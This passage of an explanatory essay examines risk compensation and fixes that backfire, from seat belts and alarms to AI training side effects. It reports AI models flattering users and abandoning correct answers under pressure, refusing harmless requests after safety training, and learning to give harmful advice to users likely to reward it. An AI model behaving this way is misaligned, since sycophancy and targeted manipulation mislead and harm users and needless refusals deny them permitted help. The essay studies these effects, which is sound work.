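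The longer-term data also count against risk homeostasis. If drivers were returning to a fixed level of risk, the benefit of a new seat belt law should fade as they got used to their belts. But deaths in cars were still about 8% lower four or more years after a strict law took effect.

Some older studies of seat-belt laws found more harm to people outside the car. After Britain required front-seat belts in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They left open the possibility that other factors were involved. Evans and Graham compared American states and found that deaths in cars fell by about 8%. In states with weaker seat-belt laws, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

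Even those increases would cancel only part of the benefit, because far more people die inside cars than outside them. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died in cars and about 5,000 outside them. An 8% fall in deaths inside cars would save 2,800 lives a year. If all deaths outside cars rose by 14.3%, the largest of the three increases, that would add about 700 deaths.

### Why a disappointing result does not prove compensation

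Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use in the United States from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government expected 5,536. This gap does not by itself show that drivers offset some of the benefit by driving less carefully.

But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to measurement. The government estimated the effect of belts from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, then applied that estimate to belt use among drivers in general, measured at the roadside. The two rates differ, so the forecast would have been wrong even if no one had driven differently.

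A forecast can also fail because of who responds to a law. Suppose a law persuades 20 drivers in every 100 to wear belts, and a belt halves the wearer's chance of dying in a crash. If those 20 are typical drivers, deaths should fall by 10%. If they are careful drivers who crash half as often as average, deaths will fall by only 5%, even though nobody has taken any extra risk.

### What crash records cannot show

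Most research on car safety uses crash tests or police reports instead of comparing states. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that neither kind of data can measure compensation. A driver's chance of dying on the road is the chance of having a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Crash tests and police reports provide some information about the chance of dying in a crash, but compensation mostly changes the chance of having one.

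If a driver starts wearing a seat belt and then crashes 30% more often, but the belt halves his risk of dying in each crash, his overall risk of death falls by 35%. Police reports would show that belted drivers who crash die half as often as unbelted ones, so a researcher might credit belts with a 50% fall in deaths. The reports leave out journeys without a crash, so the researcher couldn't tell from them that the driver is crashing more often.

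Research on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, has a similar weakness. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) combined the available studies and found that cars with the system had 38% to 75% fewer of the crashes it is meant to prevent, such as rollovers. Researchers usually don't know how far each car was driven, so they use the number of another kind of crash, often rear-end collisions, as a stand-in.

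In a hypothetical example, a group of cars without the system has 100 rollovers and 100 rear-end collisions. In an equal group with the system, rollovers are halved, but drivers become careless and have 20% more crashes of every kind, so they have 60 rollovers and 120 rear-end collisions. A researcher comparing rollovers with rear-end collisions would see the ratio fall from 1 to 0.5 and report a 50% reduction, although the true reduction is 40%. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn could not tell whether this had happened, because most studies lacked the information they needed. Even so, it would take a very large increase in careless driving to cancel a benefit of this size.

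Maheshri and Winston try to show how large the error is by comparing estimates for seat belts:

| Evidence | What it measures | Fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crash tests | Wearing a belt in a crash | 40–50% |
| Belted and unbelted people in the same crashed car | Wearing a belt in a crash | 42% |
| Cohen and Einav | A law that gets more people to wear belts | 4–6% |
| Anderson and colleagues | A law that gets more people to wear belts | 5–9% |

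They acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but still treat the contrast as a sign that crash data exaggerate the benefit. A simpler explanation for most of the contrast is that a law does nothing for people who already wore belts or who ignore it. About 30% of people wore belts before the laws, and a strict law added 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45% and nobody drives differently, a strict law should reduce deaths by about 11%, and a weaker law that adds 11 points should reduce them by about 6%.

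Researchers therefore need to explain the gap between 11% and the 5% to 9% they observed, rather than the gap between 45% and 5%. Risk compensation could account for some of it, but so could careful drivers being the first to obey, or errors in measuring belt use.

Maheshri and Winston also point out that American seat belt use rose from roughly 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They say it is hard to think of other changes that could have hidden a larger benefit from seat belts. But smartphones became common in those years, and a national total has no comparison group.

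Their argument about crash records is sound, so people who deny that drivers compensate cannot rely on crash tests, police reports or the studies of stability control. It also weakens the evidence for people who think drivers compensate a great deal. Peltzman's forecast included journeys without crashes, but it compared one country before and after regulation, when many other things were changing. In 2006 Winston, Maheshri and Mannering reported that riskier driving seemed to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. They used data on individual drivers, but these drivers had chosen their own cars, and people who buy safety features may differ from those who don't.

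The new argument least weakens the studies of state laws, which Maheshri and Winston themselves accept as credible. Those studies found that seat belts save lives, and most found no increase in deaths outside cars. The argument is a reason to distrust the largest estimates of what safety devices achieve, but it is not evidence that riskier behavior cancels out much of their benefit.

### When people compensate more, and when less

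Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching how people behave. When Newfoundland introduced a seat-belt law, researchers compared its drivers with those in neighbouring Nova Scotia and found no sign that they drove faster or followed other cars more closely. But ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear belts put them on at a researcher's request, and then drove faster, followed more closely and braked later. Both findings could be right, because a strong reaction among a few such drivers might hardly change the average for a whole province.

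The best-known case of strong compensation comes from a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Some of its cabs had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, and others of the same kind did not. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that the two groups had about the same number of accidents. Drivers with anti-lock brakes braked violently more often, and observers noticed that they took corners more sharply. This evidence is unusually direct because it includes behaviour as well as accidents, but it concerns one company's professional drivers, who may gain more from a faster journey than most people do.

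The economists Sobel and Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the whole benefit. Racing drivers probably respond more to protection than commuters do, because taking risks helps them win places and prize money.

Bicycle helmets seem to produce little or no risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, two supported it, and three had mixed results. In ten of the studies, people who wore helmets behaved more safely than those who didn't. That may be only because cautious people are more likely to wear helmets, so it is weak evidence about how helmets affect behaviour.

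Only three of the studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the reviewers counted all three as evidence against risk compensation. In one of them, cyclists who usually wore helmets rode more slowly without them. As the reviewers noted, it does not logically follow that putting on a helmet makes someone ride faster. But a cyclist who adjusts to risk would slow down without protection, so the study gives the theory at least some support.

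Both supportive studies came from the same British laboratory. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes an experiment in which people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. The helmet could not protect them from anything in the game, so the result doesn't fit Peltzman's idea of a driver who weighs risks and benefits. It also doesn't show what they would do on a bicycle.

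Evidence from outside transport is also mostly reassuring. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau asked in the BMJ in 2020 whether face masks would make people careless about other precautions against covid-19. They looked at systematic reviews of measures including HIV prevention and vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, and found little sign that people cancelled the benefits by taking more risks.

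According to Vrolix's summary, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. People must notice the safety measure, and it must affect them, for example by making a task easier or helping them feel safer. They must also have a reason to take more risk and the freedom to do so. If any condition is missing, Hedlund expects little or no compensation.

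These conditions help explain the Munich taxi results. The drivers could feel the new brakes working, had a reason to hurry and could choose how to drive. A driver gets no feedback from a stronger windscreen until he hits it. Other researchers have similarly predicted that people respond more to devices that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than to devices that only reduce injuries, such as airbags. But Hedlund drew up his conditions after many of these studies had appeared, so their fit with the older cases is not an independent test.

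All four of Hedlund's conditions also hold for the software engineers who stop reading an AI agent's changes once it has a monitor, so he would expect risk compensation there. We can't estimate from his conditions how many mistakes the engineers would then miss, or whether those would outweigh the mistakes the monitor catches.

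## How can a fix bring back the problem it was meant to solve?

In the "fixes that fail" pattern, a remedy eases a problem but later contributes to it. The pattern comes from system dynamics, the study of how things change over time when effects feed back on their causes, and the management writer Peter Senge described it in his 1990 book *The Fifth Discipline*. Simple arithmetic shows how a fix can bring a problem back. Evidence that this has happened is harder to find, because most of the accidents and studies that writers cite, including those about AI, establish only part of the pattern.

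### Why early results mislead

Suppose a company's software contains 10 faults. Each month its programmers introduce 2 more, and 20% of the existing faults disappear as the company retires old code, so the total stays at 10. The company then starts patching, which removes a further 30% of the faults each month. But each patch also causes an average of *b* new faults, which appear three months later.

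The total settles when monthly gains equal monthly losses. If it settles at *L*, then 2 + 0.3*bL* = 0.5*L*, which gives *L* = 2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.3*b*).

| New faults per patch (*b*) | After 3 months | After 4 months | After 8 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 40 |

For the first three months all four programmes look equally good, because none of the faults caused by patches have appeared yet. The company can't tell a good programme from a disastrous one in those months, however carefully it measures its progress.

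Here *b* is the offset, counted in faults. When *b* is 0.5, the total rises from 4.8 back to 5.7, which is still much better for the company than the original 10. When *b* is 1, patching eventually achieves nothing, and above 1 it makes things worse. Above about 1.67, the number of faults never stops growing.

If faults return, the company may decide to remove them faster. Suppose it had removed 60% of faults each month instead of 30%. Only 2.6 would remain after three months, whatever the value of *b*. The extra effort is worthwhile if *b* is 0.5, because the long-run total falls from 5.7 to 4, but if *b* is 1.5, the total now grows without limit.

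Stopping can also look like a mistake, because faults from earlier patches keep appearing. Suppose *b* is 1.5 and the company stops patching when the total reaches 40. The total climbs to 69 over the next three months before it starts to fall back towards 10. A manager who looked only at those three months would probably start patching again. Kim adds that people in such loops often know about the side effects but find the immediate problem more pressing.

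Senge drew the pattern as a diagram of arrows. When Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson tried to simulate it on a computer in *Simulation of Systems Archetypes*, they found that they could build two quite different models from it. In both, the problem shrank at first and then came back and grew, and a stronger fix only delayed its return. In the software example, stronger patching helps whenever *b* is below 1. The results differ because the models use different assumptions and numbers, which the diagram doesn't supply. A plausible diagram is therefore not evidence that a fix will fail. Such evidence would have to show that the fix eased a problem and later made the same problem worse, and, if the problem is supposed to spiral, that people responded with more of the fix.

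### Relief that leaves the cause alone

Someone who takes painkillers for a toothache may put off seeing a dentist because the tooth no longer hurts. Senge called this "shifting the burden". The painkillers let the decay get worse only by removing the pressure to treat it, whereas in a fix that fails, the remedy itself makes the problem worse. A filter that blocks a chatbot's instructions for making poisons could shift the burden if its developer then saw no need to retrain the model.

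Dowling and colleagues also simulated this pattern. With a quick remedy, the problem fell by about 40% and stayed at that level, because a side effect of the remedy weakened the lasting solution. When they left out the quick remedy, the problem got worse at first and then fell almost to zero.

The two patterns call for different responses. The software company with a *b* of 1.5 should stop patching or learn to write better patches. The person with a toothache can keep taking painkillers, as long as they also see a dentist.

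In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson apply both patterns to workplace accidents. For shifting the burden, they cite a study of teams that investigated serious incidents at nuclear plants. The teams tended to settle on a few immediate causes with obvious, easy solutions that powerful people would accept, and made little effort to look deeper. This shows that easy fixes can crowd out deeper ones, but not how many later incidents a deeper investigation would have prevented.

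Marais and Leveson's example of a fix that fails is a factory where machines keep breaking down. Managers blame poor maintenance, so they write more detailed procedures and discipline workers who make mistakes. Skilled workers leave and others hide problems, which leads to more breakdowns and more discipline. As evidence, Marais and Leveson cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's promise not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions. Reports tripled after the promise, then fell to a sixth of that number when the agency withdrew it. This is good evidence that people hide incidents when they fear punishment, but it doesn't show that near-collisions became more common or that the agency responded by punishing more pilots.

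### Backups that add risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons. One of the new guards might be working for the terrorists, each guard might be less careful because others are on duty, and the extra guards might lead to risk compensation.

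Sagan compares the infiltrator to an engine fire. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine stops on 1 flight in 1,000, and each catches fire and destroys the aircraft on 1 flight in 100,000. With a single engine, about 1,010 flights in a million would end in a crash. A second engine cuts that to about 21, because two engines rarely stop on the same flight. A third raises it to about 30, because it adds another possible fire and the risk of every engine stopping was already very small.

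The first backup in this example is very valuable, and Sagan's critics make a similar point about real systems. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, note that backups seldom fail independently, since the same outside forces act on all of them, but find that adding one still generally makes failure less likely. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overstated the dangers of redundancy.

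Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's reasons into a simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security falls short. As the force outgrows their ability to supervise it, each guard becomes more likely to be an infiltrator. Security improves at first but declines before it reaches the target, so the managers keep hiring guards until they run out of money. Carelessness among the guards makes the problem worse, but risk compensation alone doesn't make the hiring backfire. The simulation contains a complete feedback loop, but Ghaffarzadegan built it from Sagan's hypotheses because real data on security are scarce, so it shows that the argument is consistent without showing that any nuclear site became less safe.

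Real accidents show that safety equipment can cause harm. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). The safety feature caused the kind of accident it was meant to help prevent, but this single accident doesn't show a cycle of repeated fixes.

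A backup can also stop people from looking for faults. Marais and Leveson describe a US Air Force system with a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve in case the first one stuck. When an operator pressed the button to open the first valve, a light indicated that it was open. But the light showed only that power had reached the valve, which was still shut. The operator saw no need for the second valve, and the system exploded. According to Marais and Leveson, the engineers had been so confident in the backup that they never checked the wiring.

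Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) adds that conscientious workers may defeat a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. For example, they prop open locked doors or write down passwords they have to change too often. If managers respond with stricter rules, workers have more reason to get around them, so the cycle would repeat. Norman offers this as an observation and doesn't measure how often it happens.

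### Automation and alarms

Engineers often automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable, but still expect someone to watch the machine and take over if it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this can make human error more likely in an emergency. Operators lose skills that they no longer practise. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also tend to take over only after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

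The damage can take years to appear. Bainbridge points out that the first people to supervise an automated plant are often its former manual operators, who still have skills that their successors never acquire. A company that judges automation by its first few years may therefore make the same mistake as the software company that judges patching after three months. Later accidents may persuade engineers to automate even more, which would repeat the cycle.

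In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) connect Bainbridge's argument with a 2018 crash in Arizona. An Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over, did not stop the car from hitting and killing her. The crash shows that a person can be a poor backup, but not whether automation had weakened the driver's skills or whether such cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones.

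Alarms are supposed to help people notice rare dangers, but people learn to ignore them if most are false, which is called alarm fatigue. In June 2009, a faulty track circuit in Washington's Metro stopped the automatic control system from detecting a train near Fort Totten station, and another train ran into it. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reported that nine people died and emergency services took 52 to hospital. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC Metro crash was failure of both track*, the system had been producing about 8,000 false alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten* reproduces the investigators' findings, including that nobody could have expected controllers to notice the coming collision among so many routine alarms.

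Hospitals have a similar problem with alarms from patient monitors. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of these alarms were false. Intensive care nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and sometimes ignored them or switched them off. American regulators have linked deaths to alarm fatigue.

This is strong evidence that too many alarms can defeat their purpose. For a full loop, managers would also have to add more alarms because of the dangers staff miss. That is easy to imagine, since an alarm is an obvious response, but neither the Metro collision nor the hospital figures show it.

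### Why safe parts do not make a safe system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and co-author of two of the works above, has a general explanation for why fixes go wrong. "Safety is a system property, not a component property", she writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). An inspector can test whether a valve opens reliably, but can't tell from the valve alone whether a chemical plant is safe. The plant's safety depends on what else happens when the valve opens, and on what the operators believe it has done.

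The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how working parts can combine to cause an accident. As Dulac and colleagues explain, its legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software was programmed to treat such signals as a landing, so it shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how they would interact, so making either more reliable would not have helped.

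If Leveson is right, a chatbot's refusal rate in a laboratory test can't establish that a product using it is safe. The product also includes filters, other software and people, any of which may behave differently after a fix. But her theory doesn't predict that the original problem will return, because a change in how parts interact can also make a system safer.

Dulac and colleagues use the same theory to argue that engineers can make a system safer without adding devices that might fail, either by simplifying it or by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They are disputing the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, partly because each added safety device makes the system more complex.

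### Have researchers found such a loop in AI?

The closest example in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can adjust the model until its predictions meet a measure of fairness. But police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already watch closely, and if developers retrain the model on those arrests, its predictions become biased again.

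This feedback loop explains why correcting the model once may not be enough. But the new bias comes from how police work, not from the fairness adjustment. The adjustment would be a fix that fails if, for example, it made police trust the model more and send even more patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Dobbe describes the retraining loop without measuring it, and doesn't suggest that the adjustment contributes to it.

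Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One is that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. In their view, AI developers ignore this lesson when they rely on filters and separate "guard" models for safety, or treat good test scores as proof that a system is safe. They also mention a faulty 2024 update to a widely used security program, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. Software meant to protect computers disabled them, much as the zirconium had blocked the reactor's coolant. But the program was not an alignment fix, and it failed immediately rather than through a slow feedback loop.

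Their other lessons concern underestimated risks, bad incentives, constant time pressure, suppressed bad news and blame shifted to operators. These are good reasons to examine how a company decides on its fixes and whom it listens to. But a resemblance between an AI company and NASA doesn't show that a particular fix brought back the problem it was meant to solve. To show that, researchers would have to follow the fix through several versions of a model and compare them with versions developed without it.

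## Does fixing one fault in an AI model create others?

A single side effect is easier to prove than a cycle, because researchers only need to compare a model with and without the fix. Such comparisons have clearly shown that training meant to make models helpful has also made them quicker to abandon correct answers, and that training them to keep to their answers has made some of them ignore good evidence. Other fixes have worked with little measured harm. Researchers often chose these cases because they suspected a side effect, so we can't use them to estimate how common side effects are. A reliable estimate would require studies that test many fixes at once.

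### Why training on approval can encourage flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

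Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, to see whether human ratings caused sycophancy. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's views, though they also preferred truthful ones. Two kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before this training began. The ratings therefore rewarded sycophancy but may not have been its main source.

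Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes sycophancy worse. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for high rewards.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting the user. With β at 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If correcting the user earns 1 point more instead, the same training reduces sycophancy, and with β at 1 the model agrees only 8% of the time.

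Shapira and colleagues found that reward models, which predict human ratings, scored agreement above correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a false belief. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This split may explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

A more recent paper, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), tracked sycophancy through each stage of training in 13 versions of small open models from five families. Base models already gave weight to a wrong claim when it came with the question, but they mostly kept a correct answer when the user then objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training was more likely to drop the correct answer. Most released versions dropped more than half of the correct answers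 they held least firmly.

In one family of models, this habit was worst after fine-tuning on example answers. Later training on comparisons between answers reduced it, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

Developers haven't eliminated sycophancy. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over five messages. The models gave in or flattered the user in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations designed to provoke this. Simpler tests can miss sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 22 of 24 sycophancy rates for recent models were zero, probably because the tests had become too easy.

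Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. They also measured how sycophancy affects people's choices, in an experiment with 1,500 participants. Their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but talking to it still moved people away from that leaning on average, and made them more accurate on tasks with correct answers. A version told to be more sycophantic moved them less. In these tasks, which were mostly economic decisions, sycophancy seems to have made advice less useful without making it worse than no advice. The result may not apply to someone in a mental health crisis.

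### The GPT‑4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy involved GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information, so it was only partly an alignment fix. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward answers during training.

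The new model flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behavior went against the company's written rules for its models.

OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

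| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results were generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety tests | These focused mainly on malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update added to training. It was therefore likely to favour a model that pleased people, whether or not it served them well. The heart-rhythm recordings in the arrhythmia trial had a similar weakness, because they measured what the drugs were good at changing. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

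Late on Sunday 27 April, engineers changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The timing leaves little doubt that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also didn't publish sycophancy rates from before and after the update, so the size of the side effect is unknown. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

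### What happens when developers treat sycophancy

Users who object to a model's answer are sometimes right, so training the model to stand firm can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure, then tested whether they would still correct wrong answers when shown evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training made a Llama 3.1 model 33 percentage points less likely to give up a correct answer, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong one after reading a reference note.

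Across four models and four sets of questions, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, it also lowered at least one of two measures of how well the model responded to evidence, though sometimes by only a point or two. The other four cases all involved Qwen3, which yielded least before the training and yielded more on every set of questions after it.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) had already reported a similar side effect. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections.

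Leading commercial models show the same pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers, half of them right and half wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Much of Opus's apparent resistance to flattery may therefore be a general reluctance to change its answers.

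To find out why the two behaviours move together, the same researchers switched off a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models became less sycophantic and largely kept their other abilities, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. This is good evidence that the two behaviours share some weights, so suppressing one can damage the other.

Changing a model's instructions is less invasive than retraining it, but it has side effects too. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy reduced shifts from right to wrong answers by up to 6.5 percentage points. It also made DeepSeek and Doubao replace about a fifth of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty when step-by-step reasoning was switched off, though this happened less often when it was on.

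Pulipaka and colleagues tested an instruction to put accuracy first. It made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made them more likely to ignore or misrepresent feelings that a user had shared. They then wrote a second instruction that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of the models failed:

| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT‑6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT‑6 Astra: cold |
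|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | At most 1.8% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The models, test scenarios and simulated user stayed the same, so the change in instructions probably explains these differences. If the two kinds of failure are equally bad and the conversations that provoke them are equally common, the accuracy instruction has an offset of about 0.6 for both models. If a cold reply is twice as bad as a sycophantic one, the offset is about 1.2 or 1.3, and the instruction does more harm than good.

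The second instruction corrected the coldness and kept most of the benefit. But Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted it by hand to score well under their own rules, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

### Confidence, variety and reasoning

Training can also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT‑4 was well calibrated before the later stages of training and much less so afterwards.

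Yao and colleagues found signs of the same problem in newer open models, though they measured confidence rather than calibration itself. Training after the base stage multiplied the first choice's lead, measured in log-odds, by about two to twenty, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. Released versions typically gave their first choice a probability of at least 89%, well above their accuracy.

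This overconfidence can hide sycophancy. A wrong suggestion may influence a confident model as much as a hesitant one but be less likely to change its answer. A test that counts changed answers would make the confident model look less sycophantic, even though the same confidence also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier have proposed blending a model's weights from before and after the training as a partial repair.

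Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar prompts but also made their answers less varied than fine-tuning alone did. Someone who asks such a model for ten story ideas may get nearly the same idea several times. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety without retraining, by asking models for several answers with a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by their measure.

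The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT‑4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, which suggests that RLHF did almost no harm. But Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that training reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely lowered their scores on reasoning tests, an effect they called a "safety tax".

In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, three of four models scored 5 to 9 percentage points lower on mathematical word problems after being trained to resist pressure, even when no user challenged them. The fourth scored 5 points higher. When the training also included examples of changing an answer in response to evidence, two of the three models that had declined scored about the same as before any of this training, and the third still scored 5 points lower. The effect on mathematical performance seems to depend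 on the model and the choice of training examples.

### From harmful answers to needless refusals

Chat assistants have also been through something close to a treatment cascade. Early models would give dangerous instructions if asked, so developers trained them to refuse. Meta reported a side effect in its 2023 paper on Llama 2. The more safety examples it used in training, the more often the model refused harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous. As with metoclopramide, a larger dose had a larger effect, which is good evidence of cause. Developers then retrained their models to refuse less. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused needlessly and said the new ones did so much less. This is evidence of the second treatment, but it doesn't show whether that treatment let some harmful answers back in, because Claude 3 also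 differed from its predecessors in many other ways. Developers knew that safety training was a cause of the needless refusals, whereas the doctors who diagnosed Parkinson's disease had mistaken a drug's side effect for a separate illness. That knowledge made this cascade easier to interrupt.

### Fixes with little measured cost

Some fixes have improved the targeted behaviour without harming anything else that researchers measured. When Ma and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 model to resist pressure on questions about little-known people and things, it became 42 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer. It also became about 10 points more likely to correct a wrong one when shown evidence, and its ordinary accuracy rose by 8 points. However, similar training on fact-checking questions made the same model much worse at using evidence.

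Training models on both skills together gave better results overall, improving resistance to pressure and response to evidence in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In the 2025 work on reinforcement learning, models trained with one method resisted sycophancy while still accepting 65% to 80% of valid corrections, compared with less than half after ordinary fine-tuning.

Some side effects may come from a fix's training material rather than its aim. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) points out that developers who reuse example answers from an older, weaker model may teach the new model the old one's limitations. They can avoid this by removing the user's misleading hint from each question, having the new model answer it, and using those answers as the training examples.

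### Why one test setting is not enough

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed that models trained on simulated users' approval can learn to give harmful advice mainly to people who will reward it. In one experiment, favourite colour was the only clue to who these people were, and the model learned to use it.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested which models were most prone to this. They trained 11 open models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, in three simulated settings. Half of the users would approve of harmful or biased answers, and half would not. One of the approving users was an aspiring fashion model who wanted encouragement to smoke to stay thin. They then measured how much more harmful the answers were for users who would approve than for those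 who would not.

They calculated how closely this gap followed a model's size, and how closely it followed the model's score on an existing sycophancy test. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that larger or safer-scoring models did more harm:

| Setting | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with size | Correlation with a safer sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging a harmful habit | −0.84 | +0.31 |
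| General advice | Encouraging someone to start a harmful habit | +0.81 | −0.87 |
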